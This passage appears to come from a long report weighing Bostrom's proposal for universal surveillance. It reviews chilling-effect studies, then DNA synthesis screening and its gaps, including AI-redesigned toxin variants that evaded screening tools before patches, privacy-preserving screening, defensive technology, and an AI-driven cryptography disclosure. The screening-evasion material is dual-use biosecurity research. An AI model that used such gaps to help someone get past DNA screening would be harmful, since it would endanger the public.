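Penney, a legal scholar, counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose the articles by matching them to a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His data covered 81 million page views from January 2012 to August 2014.

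He fitted one straight line to the monthly totals before June 2013 and another to those afterwards, to estimate both a sudden drop and a change in the longer trend. He left the article on Hamas out of his main analysis because wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 had sharply increased its readership. Views of the other 47 articles dropped by 24 per cent. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

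Penney ran the same analysis on other groups of articles, since Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that June.

| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% | Yes |
| The 30 that raters found most sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |

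The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison group. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by 24 percentage points more than views of the infrastructure articles and 11 more than views of Wikipedia as a whole, but only 7 more than views of the security articles. When Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's total to resemble the previous month's, the drop in the security articles shrank to 7 per cent, which supports his case. But he analysed each group separately, and a significant drop in one group but not in another does not establish that the two drops differ.

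The study received unusually close scrutiny because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used it in a lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had peaked in readership before May 2013. An earlier peak does not rule out a drop in June, however, because readership varies from month to month. He also noted that the four most-read articles were about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which people look up for many reasons.

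His best objection is that total readership peaked in April 2013 and was already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, named the Boston Marathon bombings that April as one possible reason. If the attack temporarily drew readers to articles about terrorism, the return to normal readership would look much like a chilling effect.

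Salzberg also argued that adding together such different articles exaggerated the statistical significance. Penney (2019), in *Second Penney Declaration*, replied that Salzberg had relied on graphs instead of formal tests, and that graphs can mislead. Salzberg then ran a test and found that the articles did differ systematically. The courts never settled the argument, because the case ended in February 2023 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

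Penney's evidence is weaker for a lasting effect than for a sudden one. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that he counted only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to their phones. Desktop views of English Wikipedia have fallen by more than half since a peak between late 2012 and late 2013, according to *Wikipedia pageviews*. The move to phones could turn a rising trend into a falling one, though it could hardly cause a large drop in a single month. Salzberg extended the figures to November 2018 and found no long-term decline, even after correcting for mobile use. A temporary drop in June 2013 remains plausible, but the bombings make it hard to say how much of it the disclosures caused.

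Google searches are a useful check because they covered many more subjects. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Close to 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get the searcher into trouble. After the disclosures, searches for terms with above-average ratings for trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10 per cent, and the fall was larger in the United States than elsewhere. People in the other countries also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend, but Americans did not.

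Marthews and Tucker repeated the calculation for June 2012 and found no such fall, so the time of year is an unlikely explanation. The result also held when they allowed for the amount of news coverage. But the version published in 2017 found a smaller reduction, of 4 per cent, according to Penney (2018) in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*.

The choice of search terms is a weakness. The homeland security list included words as harmless as "agriculture", and its terms averaged only 1.62 for trouble with the government on a scale from 1 to 5. As a comparison group, Marthews and Tucker used Google's 50 top searches of 2013, which Google compiled in December. A search that became popular because of an autumn event would rise after June anyway, making the sensitive terms seem to fall more by comparison. Repeating the test on 2012 cannot detect this problem. However, the problem cannot explain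 the whole result, because searches for the sensitive terms also fell in absolute terms.

Some people may have searched elsewhere instead of giving up. The private search engine DuckDuckGo had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are a small share of all searches, so even a few people switching could affect the results. Penney also could not tell whether readers who avoided Wikipedia found the information somewhere else. Another analysis, using Microsoft Bing data only up to January 2014, found that the disclosures had little effect on web users.

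A strong reason to read can also outweigh the fear of being noticed. During the Gaza war of July 2014, the Hamas article had 1.2 million views, about 17 times its usual monthly readership. In the November 2012 war, before the disclosures, it had about 930,000 views, although that war was much shorter.

Even a small effect could matter if it discouraged people from reading about certain topics. To judge whether a surveillance system was still necessary, citizens would have to read about weapons and the people who want to use them, which is the kind of reading most likely to look suspicious.

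### Speaking

Unlike before-and-after studies, experiments can rule out events such as the Boston bombings as an explanation, because the researcher chooses at random who is reminded of surveillance. The best known is Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016). She recruited about 250 American adults for an online survey, and some first read terms of agreement warning that the government might monitor their online activity. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or like it.

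According to Penney's summary, the reminder made people less willing to express their views, especially if they thought those views were unpopular. The effect was clearest among people who considered government surveillance necessary. This is discouraging for Bostrom's proposal, because in a vulnerable world most people might accept monitoring as necessary for survival, and their consent would not stop them from censoring themselves. But Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do about one political question, minutes after a single reminder.

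In the 1970s, the psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo found a similar effect in an experiment on spoken opinions. They recorded students giving their views on marijuana, and those who thought the police might see the recordings were less likely to argue for legalization. By contrast, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found in 2013 that the risk of embarrassing exposure online did little to make people behave more conventionally. They acknowledged that their participants had chosen whether to accept that risk, which may have biased the result.

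Surveys find much larger effects than the web data do. In Penney's survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, published in 2017, 78 per cent said that knowing about possible government surveillance would make them more careful about what they searched for, and 62 per cent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. Far fewer people report having changed their behaviour. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 17 per cent of Americans who had heard of the programmes had changed how they used search engines at least somewhat. The gap suggests that people overestimate how much surveillance would change them, although a share of people is not the same as a share of searches.

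Averages can also hide large changes among a few people. O'Neal (2015), reviewing research on surveillance since September 2001, concluded that certain groups had substantially changed their work and lives. In a 2013 survey by the writers' organization PEN, 28 per cent of 520 American writers said they had curtailed or avoided some online activities because they feared surveillance. Worried writers may have been more likely to respond. Even so, losing a few unusual opinions could matter more than the average suggests, since new moral and political ideas often start with a handful of people.

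Interviews help explain what people avoid and why. In a study described in The Signpost's *Recent research* (2016), three Drexel University researchers interviewed Wikipedia editors and users of Tor, software that hides who is browsing. One editor had stopped adding sensitive references to the article about Snowden, in case someone traced them back. British journalists told other researchers that surveillance had affected their reporting.

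Being watched is much more dangerous where the authorities may beat or imprison the people they watch. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who described censoring themselves and becoming wary of whom they met and trusted. These interviews cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of the violence behind it. But a worldwide system would have to operate under violent governments as well as mild ones, so evidence from Western democracies alone probably understates the harm.

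Most of these studies concern human watchers, or leave it unclear who is watching. Bostrom's Panopticon would use software to examine nearly everything first. The evidence so far suggests that people mind being watched by software more than being watched by a person. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) told some participants in a brainstorming task that AI was monitoring them, and others that a person was. Those who thought AI was watching produced fewer ideas and complained more. This was a short exercise resembling office work, and the supposed monitors also told participants to try harder.

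In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020) examined 9,818 Twitter accounts before and after their owners received copyright notices generated by software. They found evidence that the notices made people less active. However, a legal threat is a punishment as well as a sign of monitoring, so silent monitoring might have less effect.

### Believing

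None of these studies tested whether people who felt watched changed their opinions. People might keep their opinions but stop voicing them, or they might encounter fewer unusual ideas and eventually come to believe the conventional views they had only been repeating.

The difference between hiding dissent and never forming it would matter a great deal if the surveillance ever ended. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone because so many people had hidden their opposition. Once some began to speak openly, others quickly joined them. People could not reveal dissent in this way if they had never had the chance to form it.

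The closest evidence on lasting attitudes comes from the East German study, which found less trust in counties where the Stasi had more informers. It did not measure moral or political beliefs.

There is also some evidence that surveillance affects basic mental processes such as perception. In *Big brother* (2024), Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert asked about 50 volunteers to spot faces that a visual trick had hidden from awareness. Volunteers who knew that cameras were filming them noticed the faces faster, although they reported little concern about the cameras. This suggests that people can respond to being watched without realizing it, but it does not show whether they would reason less freely about a hard question.

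To measure changes in belief, researchers would have to follow people for years and get honest answers from them. This is hardest where surveillance is strictest, because answering a questionnaire also puts a person's views on record. People who were afraid to disagree would give the same answers as people who had changed their minds.

### Getting used to it

If people stop noticing surveillance, its effects on what they say and read might fade. The Helsinki Privacy Experiment, which Oulasvirta and colleagues described in 2012, is probably the closest anyone has come to testing this with constant surveillance. Ten households volunteered to live with cameras and microphones in their homes. The researchers also logged their use of computers, phones and televisions. After six months, many participants had got used to the monitoring, including some who disliked it.

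The volunteers had also found ways around the surveillance, such as having private conversations elsewhere. Bostrom's system would leave no unmonitored place to go, so the volunteers' adjustment may be weak evidence of how people would adapt to it. They had also agreed to take part, knew that researchers and not the police were watching, and could leave.

Studies of the 2013 disclosures disagree about how fast people adapt. Marthews and Tucker found a slightly larger fall in sensitive searches over the whole of 2013 than in the first five weeks after the disclosures, so people showed no sign of getting used to surveillance by December. Salzberg's figures, which run to 2018, suggest that any drop in Wikipedia reading eventually disappeared. But readers might have returned because they had forgotten about the NSA, and a camera worn around the neck would be harder to forget.

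People who no longer think about the cameras may speak freely again, or they may still be cautious out of habit without noticing it. In either case they would report that surveillance did not bother them, so getting used to it would not necessarily be a good sign.

In a 1995 review of survey experiments, Eleanor Singer and colleagues found that assurances of confidentiality made people somewhat more willing to answer sensitive questions. In other work, Singer found that long, elaborate assurances could backfire, apparently by making people suspicious. Schlund and Zitek found that people objected less to AI monitoring when its stated purpose was to help them improve rather than judge them.

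These results suggest that privacy rules could reduce the particular fear Bostrom describes. If neighbours and employers could never see the recordings, people would have less reason to worry about mobs or damage to their careers. Fear of the government is harder to remove, because current or later governments could break any promise about how stored recordings will be used. Someone deciding whether to defend an unpopular view therefore has to consider who might be in power thirty years later.

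A before-and-after study could not measure the effect of lifelong surveillance on people born under it, because they would have no "before". Researchers would need to compare them with unwatched people elsewhere, but Bostrom's argument requires surveillance to cover the whole world. If it made everyone slightly more conventional, there would be no unwatched people left whose behaviour could reveal the change.

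## Tests of narrower safeguards: screening, privacy-preserving checks and defensive technology

Bostrom grants that governments could guard against some black balls without monitoring everyone. He suggests, for example, reducing the risk from engineered diseases by vetting laboratory staff, licensing amateur biologists and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Some such safeguards now exist, and researchers have tested several.

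### Screening DNA orders

Most people who wanted to build a virus without a sample of it would need synthetic DNA. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order, and laboratories can make their own with benchtop machines. A check on synthetic DNA affects only people who buy it or the machines that make it.

Scientists first made an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, when each nucleotide cost more than $10. According to Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

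*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the usual checks, which run roughly as follows:

1. A customer submits a sequence and explains who they are and what it is for.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. It also compares the protein that the sequence encodes, because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein.
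3. If the resemblance exceeds a set threshold, an expert reviews the order.
4. The supplier checks that the customer and institution are genuine and that the stated purpose is plausible.
5. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.

The software is good at recognizing familiar threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent test sequences to the developers of several screening tools without saying which were dangerous. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* that every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences.

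Coverage is a bigger problem. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily screen only an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. Suppliers also cannot see one another's orders. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments that together would have been enough to make the 1918 influenza virus.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least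 eight years. Benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Laboratories that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and someone planning mass murder would probably not have federal funding. Some suppliers may screen everyone, but they are not required to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier and customer, drawing on two bipartisan bills. A future president could weaken the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

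*New US Rules on Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026) summarizes comments to *Science* in which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University named further gaps. The policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. People can also alter microbes without ordering synthetic DNA. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

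Even the field's goals may fall short of what a Type-1 vulnerability would require. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the two were independent, about 72 per cent of suppliers would do both. Attackers would choose careless suppliers if they knew which ones they were, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to keep attackers uncertain about this.

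### When AI rewrites the sequence

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worried that AI could redesign a toxin so that screening software no longer recognized it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares such a redesign to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, on computers only, and ran them through four screening tools, but thousands got through. After developers patched the software, the tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants that computer models rated most likely to keep their function.

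The study could not establish how many of the variants would have worked, because nobody made the proteins. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory. They concluded that AI systems at the time could not reliably redesign a protein to both keep its activity and escape detection.

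In 2026 Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues retested the patched tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, this time on fragments of redesigned proteins. Two of the four tools performed well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and updated versions of the other two performed better than the originals. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, scores at that length ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. The real scores might be lower, because the researchers used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the tools had already detected at full length.

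All these tools check sequences for resemblance to known threats, so they will become less effective as AI learns to design working proteins that resemble nothing in the database. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a sequence does, beginning with toxins, but no such system was ready for routine use as of July 2026. The patched gap involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. Missing an order for one could lead to murders, which is far less harm than a missed order for a pandemic virus could cause.

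The researchers also had to decide whom to tell. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), they alerted the industry consortium and federal biosecurity experts, then worked on patches before publishing. They faced an information hazard like Szilard's, but it was smaller and could be remedied. Once they had patches, they could disclose that the weakness existed, but they still withhold the most sensitive data. Scientists must apply to an international biosecurity organization in Geneva for access.

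### Checking an order without seeing it

The company that screens a customer's order can normally read it, and the order may contain a trade secret. The hazard list is sensitive too, because anyone who knew exactly what the software looked for could design an order to evade it.

Structured transparency aims to avoid this kind of conflict. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues set out a general design in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They observe that people often have to reveal far more than the one fact somebody else needs, and that whoever receives a copy of the information can use it for other purposes. A sniffer dog at an airport avoids both problems, since it signals whether a suitcase contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the contents. Trask and colleagues list five properties that a digital equivalent might need:

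- Input privacy: people can contribute information to a calculation without showing it to one another.
- Output privacy: nobody can work backwards from the result to information that should stay hidden.
- Input verification: participants can check that the information is genuine.
- Output verification: participants can check that the result came from the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance: nobody can change who learns what without the consent of those entitled to decide.

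SecureDNA, built by Baum and colleagues, applies much of this design to DNA orders. It cuts each order into short overlapping fragments and checks them against fragments of controlled sequences. It scrambles both sets using a secret key held by separate computers, called keyservers, which limit how many fragments anyone can process. If the scrambling used only a public formula, either side could scramble every likely fragment and look for matches.

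A toy calculation shows how a keyserver can help scramble a fragment without seeing it. Every result is the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the fragment's code number is 4 and the secret key is 5.

1. The supplier picks a random number, 3, and calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. It sends 18 to the keyserver.
2. The keyserver raises 18 to the power of its key, 5, which leaves 3, and sends that back.
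3. The supplier reverses the effect of its random number, in this case by raising 3 to the fourth power. This leaves 12.

Raising 4 directly to the power of 5 also leaves 12. The supplier therefore gets the scrambled fragment without learning the key, and the keyserver never received the 4. The database holds controlled fragments scrambled with the same key, so if 12 is among them, the order contains a match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could find the key by trying every possibility.

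The key is also split among five keyservers, any three of which can process a request. They refresh their shares every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three of them between refreshes. To detect somebody who divides an order between companies, the database can record which controlled fragments different suppliers have sold, without learning who bought them. This detection works only if most suppliers take part.

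Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 real orders, totalling 67 million nucleotides, from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It would have refused 0.27 per cent of them. Thirty of the refusals, or about one in 5,000 orders, were false alarms, all involving strains or mutants missing from the public database the researchers used. The system missed no controlled sequences in the sample. This is strong evidence that it rarely obstructs honest customers, but weaker evidence that it would stop attackers, since these customers were presumably not trying to evade it.

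The system is already running. A Swiss non-profit foundation offers it to suppliers for free and expects the servers to cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year. The worldwide monitoring Bostrom describes would cost over a trillion dollars, at $140 per person.

Screening still requires trust, some of which has shifted to other parties. The operators of any three keyservers could conspire to expose both the orders and the list. No software can stop a dishonest supplier from making whatever it likes, and benchtop machines need tamper-resistant hardware. A biosafety officer can authorize a laboratory to buy controlled DNA, but that check would not have stopped a trusted insider like the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

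The secrecy of the list also creates a political problem. Baum and colleagues say governments could one day screen for new threats without publicly acknowledging them. That would reduce the information hazard but make function creep hard to notice. Because the system works with any list, the public would have to trust whoever compiled it.

The same method would be much harder to apply to Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. Software can search DNA for exact matches to listed sequences, but there is no comparable list of the hand movements that precede a massacre. Encryption could hide recordings from officers until the software raised an alarm, but it could not make the alarm more accurate, so false alarms would still expose innocent people's recordings.

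### Defences that need no suspects

Screening tries to keep a weapon away from people who would use it. Protective technology could instead make the weapon much less destructive, and might eventually close the vulnerability.

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development gives priority to protective technologies, so he advises inventors to think twice before advancing technologies that make weapons easier to build, such as DNA synthesis machines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralized" or "differential". Buterin wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, and prefers those that do not require a central authority to decide who is dangerous. This preference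 matters to people who fear tyranny, because a worldwide camera network is also, in a sense, a defence.

Cleaner indoor air is a good example of defensive technology. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps reduce the amount of an airborne pathogen that people breathe in, whoever released it and whether or not anyone has seen it before. This could close a vulnerability if it prevented enough transmission. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would infect four others. If cleaner air prevented 80 per cent of transmission, each case would lead to 0.8 new cases on average and the outbreak would die out. A release that infected 1,000 people would cause about 5,000 infections in all, including the first 1,000, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + ... = 5. If cleaner air prevented only 70 per cent, each case would lead to 1.2 new cases, and the outbreak would keep growing until something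 else stopped it. Masks that halved the remaining transmission would reduce the 1.2 to 0.6, which would be low enough for the outbreak to die out.

Nobody has shown that air cleaning alone can achieve 80 per cent. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that lamps emitting far-ultraviolet light, which appears to be fairly safe for skin and eyes, cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by more than 98 per cent. Results outside the laboratory have been weaker. During a 1941 measles epidemic near Philadelphia, about 13 per cent of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much less benefit, perhaps because the children also infected one another on buses. A randomized trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found roughly a tenth fewer respiratory infections, but the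 difference could have been due to chance. To protect a population, governments would have to clean the air in most of the places where people meet.

Detecting an outbreak early would leave more time to respond. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for viruses that are spreading unusually fast, including unknown ones. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak when it has reached one person in 10,000 instead of one in 100 gains about 20 days. A sewage sample mixes the waste of thousands of people, so the method can detect pathogens without monitoring individuals. But it would give less warning of a disease that spread for months before making anyone ill, and a warning would not help if hospitals and vaccine makers were unprepared.

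The AI tools that threaten DNA screening can also help defenders. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that researchers have already designed proteins that bind to influenza and the Covid-19 virus, which could lead to better tests and treatments. The strategy in *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), includes monitoring, response and industrial preparedness as well as prevention.

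Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up. They expect freely available AI models to help malicious people make biological weapons, which seem much easier to build than to defend against, and they would rather prepare for an international halt to advanced AI development. Attackers do have an advantage, since they need only one successful release, whereas defenders need equipment in millions of buildings. But defenders only have to prevent enough infections to stop the outbreak from growing, while a surveillance system would have to catch every attacker if missing one could be fatal.

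### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A recent discovery in computer security shows how discoverers can handle a dangerous secret when a protective technology already exists. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there, but were not an immediate threat to the public.

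The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and strengthened safeguards so that their models would not help others develop similar attacks.

They also urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

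This was differential technological development in practice, partly by luck. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 to protect against future quantum computers, and they now also protect against codebreaking by AI. In July, commenting on earlier AI discoveries, the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing to new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the weaknesses had been found before a replacement existed, secrecy would have been the main defence.

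Secrecy would probably not have lasted long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports Bostrom's argument that secrecy cannot prevent rediscovery. In their statement, they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Others can learn from even a vague announcement that there is something to find, but without one, few organizations would have hurried to replace their systems.

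Secrecy also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled financial markets. Most people had to take the companies' reassurances on trust. The US government learned of the weaknesses before most of the people who depend on the affected systems. Its National Security Agency protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it has an interest both in repairing such flaws and in exploiting them before others fix them.

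The companies have sometimes published their methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with its AI. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other affected a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither threatened a system in use, so publication could warn designers without helping thieves.

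Even after the switch, anyone who has already copied messages protected by the weak methods may be able to read them. The weakness could also matter for privacy-preserving checks such as SecureDNA, which depends on elliptic curves, an older kind of cryptography that post-quantum standards are meant to replace. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether SecureDNA's is among them. If someone broke SecureDNA's algorithm, a dishonest database operator might be able to work out the key and read customers' orders.

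The comparison with Szilard is imperfect. Engineers can replace a weak code by updating software, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and distribute, and nobody knows how to protect a city from a nuclear explosion.

### How far partial measures go

Bostrom argues that narrower safeguards protect against only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time. DNA screening supports both points. It offers no protection against a bomb, and Baum and colleagues expect that it will keep most people from obtaining pandemic viruses for many years but gradually become less effective as AI becomes able to design new ones.

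Several partial safeguards can still achieve a great deal together, depending on how many people could use the weapon. Suppose each safeguard stops 90 per cent of the attempts that get past the others. The table shows how many attempts would succeed on average if everyone able to use the weapon tried once.

| People able to use the weapon | 1 safeguard | 3 safeguards | 6 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
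| 8,000 | 800 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.00008 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.000008 |

If one success would be fatal, three such safeguards might reduce the risk from eight skilled attackers to a tolerable level, but not the risk from 8,000. Real safeguards are also likely to fail together, because a trained scientist at a respected institute could pass several checks that would stop an outsider. Narrower safeguards are therefore most useful against weapons that still require rare skills, equipment or materials, and least useful against the "easy nukes" that Bostrom's case for universal monitoring depends on.

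Not all narrower safeguards require a description of the danger in advance. DNA screening needs a list of dangerous sequences, but clean air protects against airborne pathogens that nobody has imagined. Bostrom is right that no narrow measure covers every black ball, but some cover a class of them, including ones that a surveillance system would not be set up to detect.

Governments can also end narrower safeguards one at a time, an advantage that Bostrom's argument leaves out. A safeguard against one danger can stop when that danger passes, while general surveillance has to continue as long as any vulnerability remains. Officials also know what to test before they end a narrow safeguard. They may keep it out of habit or caution, as they have with nuclear inspections in South Africa, but even a permanent check on uranium or DNA orders leaves most of life unmonitored.

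Smallpox shows both the advantage and the risk. Countries stopped routine vaccination by about 1980, when the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. Most people born since then have no immunity. The danger has partly returned, because Canadian scientists announced in 2017 that they had rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from synthetic DNA. Governments have not resumed vaccinating everyone, but several store vaccine in case the disease reappears.

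## Philosophical argument: reflection on values under a permanent security regime

Universal monitoring would be harder for a government to give up than DNA order screening, which it can stop while leaving the rest of life much the same. If the danger were permanent, people would have to do all their later thinking about values under observation. How free they would be to change their minds would depend on what the system aims to prevent and what it must forbid to work.

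### The case for safety first

The simplest argument for putting security before reflection is that dead people cannot reconsider anything. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to develop the idea of the long reflection, also puts security first, as Ord does. Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes an interview in which MacAskill said that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, and then build a society that reflects as much as possible and keeps its options open. MacAskill thought this might take a million years, but that humanity had plenty of time.

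The argument is strongest when the danger is extinction. Most people would survive a disaster at Bostrom's threshold and could still reflect on their values, though perhaps under harsh emergency governments.

Supporters can add that the surveillance would leave most of life unrestricted. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, and he would measure that supermajority by power as well as by numbers. World institutions would need to settle only those disputes that could devastate civilization. Nobody would have to police religion, diet, marriage or political opinion. In principle, people could openly demand an end to the surveillance without being punished.

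In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord warns that a world run as one big country could become totalitarian or lock in bad values, and he guesses that a "bare minimum" of binding international rules would be safer. How much that minimum includes depends on who could build the weapon in question. A few thousand inspectors might be enough if only states could build it, but if anyone could build it at home, the minimum might be a camera on every person. Ord's principle would then lead to much the same system as Bostrom's.

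### A value judgement made in advance

Some critics doubt that safety and reflection can be separate stages. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the objection that reaching security may require large, irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform, such as those about global governance, space settlement and cognitive enhancement.

A state might refuse to watch its citizens continuously because it valued personal freedom "too highly" or because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom writes that if one malicious release of a virus could kill billions, such a state would be "a delinquent member of the international community". Whoever forced that state to monitor its citizens would have decided in advance, for everyone, how highly to value freedom.

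Bostrom has a reasonable defence. He would accept any other mechanism that prevented malicious use just as reliably, and a country that might let a plague loose on its neighbours cannot treat the matter as purely domestic. Waiting for philosophers to agree would also be a decision, and it could be fatal. These are good reasons to adopt a provisional answer, but if the vulnerability never closes, that answer may become permanent.

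Hanson argues that small choices by many people add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He thinks that preventing all such changes for centuries, while everyone discussed values, would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. This is a strong objection to a period of reflection that forbids irreversible change, but it does not apply directly to Bostrom's system, which is meant to make continued invention safe. A world that adopted both proposals would be more restrictive than either requires alone, because the authorities would have to hold back ordinary social change as well as weapons.

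### Facts and arguments that people may not hear

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill hoped it was no longer necessary to argue that a government whose interests differ from the people's should not decide which doctrines or arguments they may hear. In a vulnerable world, governments would have a serious reason to control what people may hear.

Some of the censorship would cover only technical details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. But Bostrom's work on information hazards also describes "idea hazards", in which the general idea is dangerous on its own because a capable person can work out the details. "Attention hazards" arise when people discuss something already public in a way that reveals its potential for harm. Attackers have many methods to consider, so a public debate that correctly identified civilization's weakest point would save them from having to search for it.

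Citizens would need that debate to decide whether the surveillance was worth keeping. Suppose a woman would accept it if the annual chance of devastation without it were 1 per cent, but not if the chance were 0.01 per cent. She cannot learn which figure is right by examining her values, however carefully. She has to get the figure from officials, and she cannot check it without seeing what they keep secret.

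Nuclear weapons have already raised this problem. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the article's author, Howard Morland, argued that letting a few experts declare topics off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. He had a point about accountability, but publication would be catastrophic if the secret were as simple as the one in the "easy nukes" scenario.

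Most moral questions do not depend on dangerous facts. People can debate what they owe to animals, to the poor or to their descendants without knowing how to make a virus. They already accept some enforced ignorance for good reasons, as when courts keep certain information from juries or medical trials conceal who received the placebo.

For questions about the surveillance itself, a panel of randomly chosen citizens could inspect the secret evidence and publish only its conclusions. The panel would have to be small, since any member might leak the evidence, and everyone else would have to trust its conclusions without seeing that evidence.

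### Ways of life that cannot be monitored

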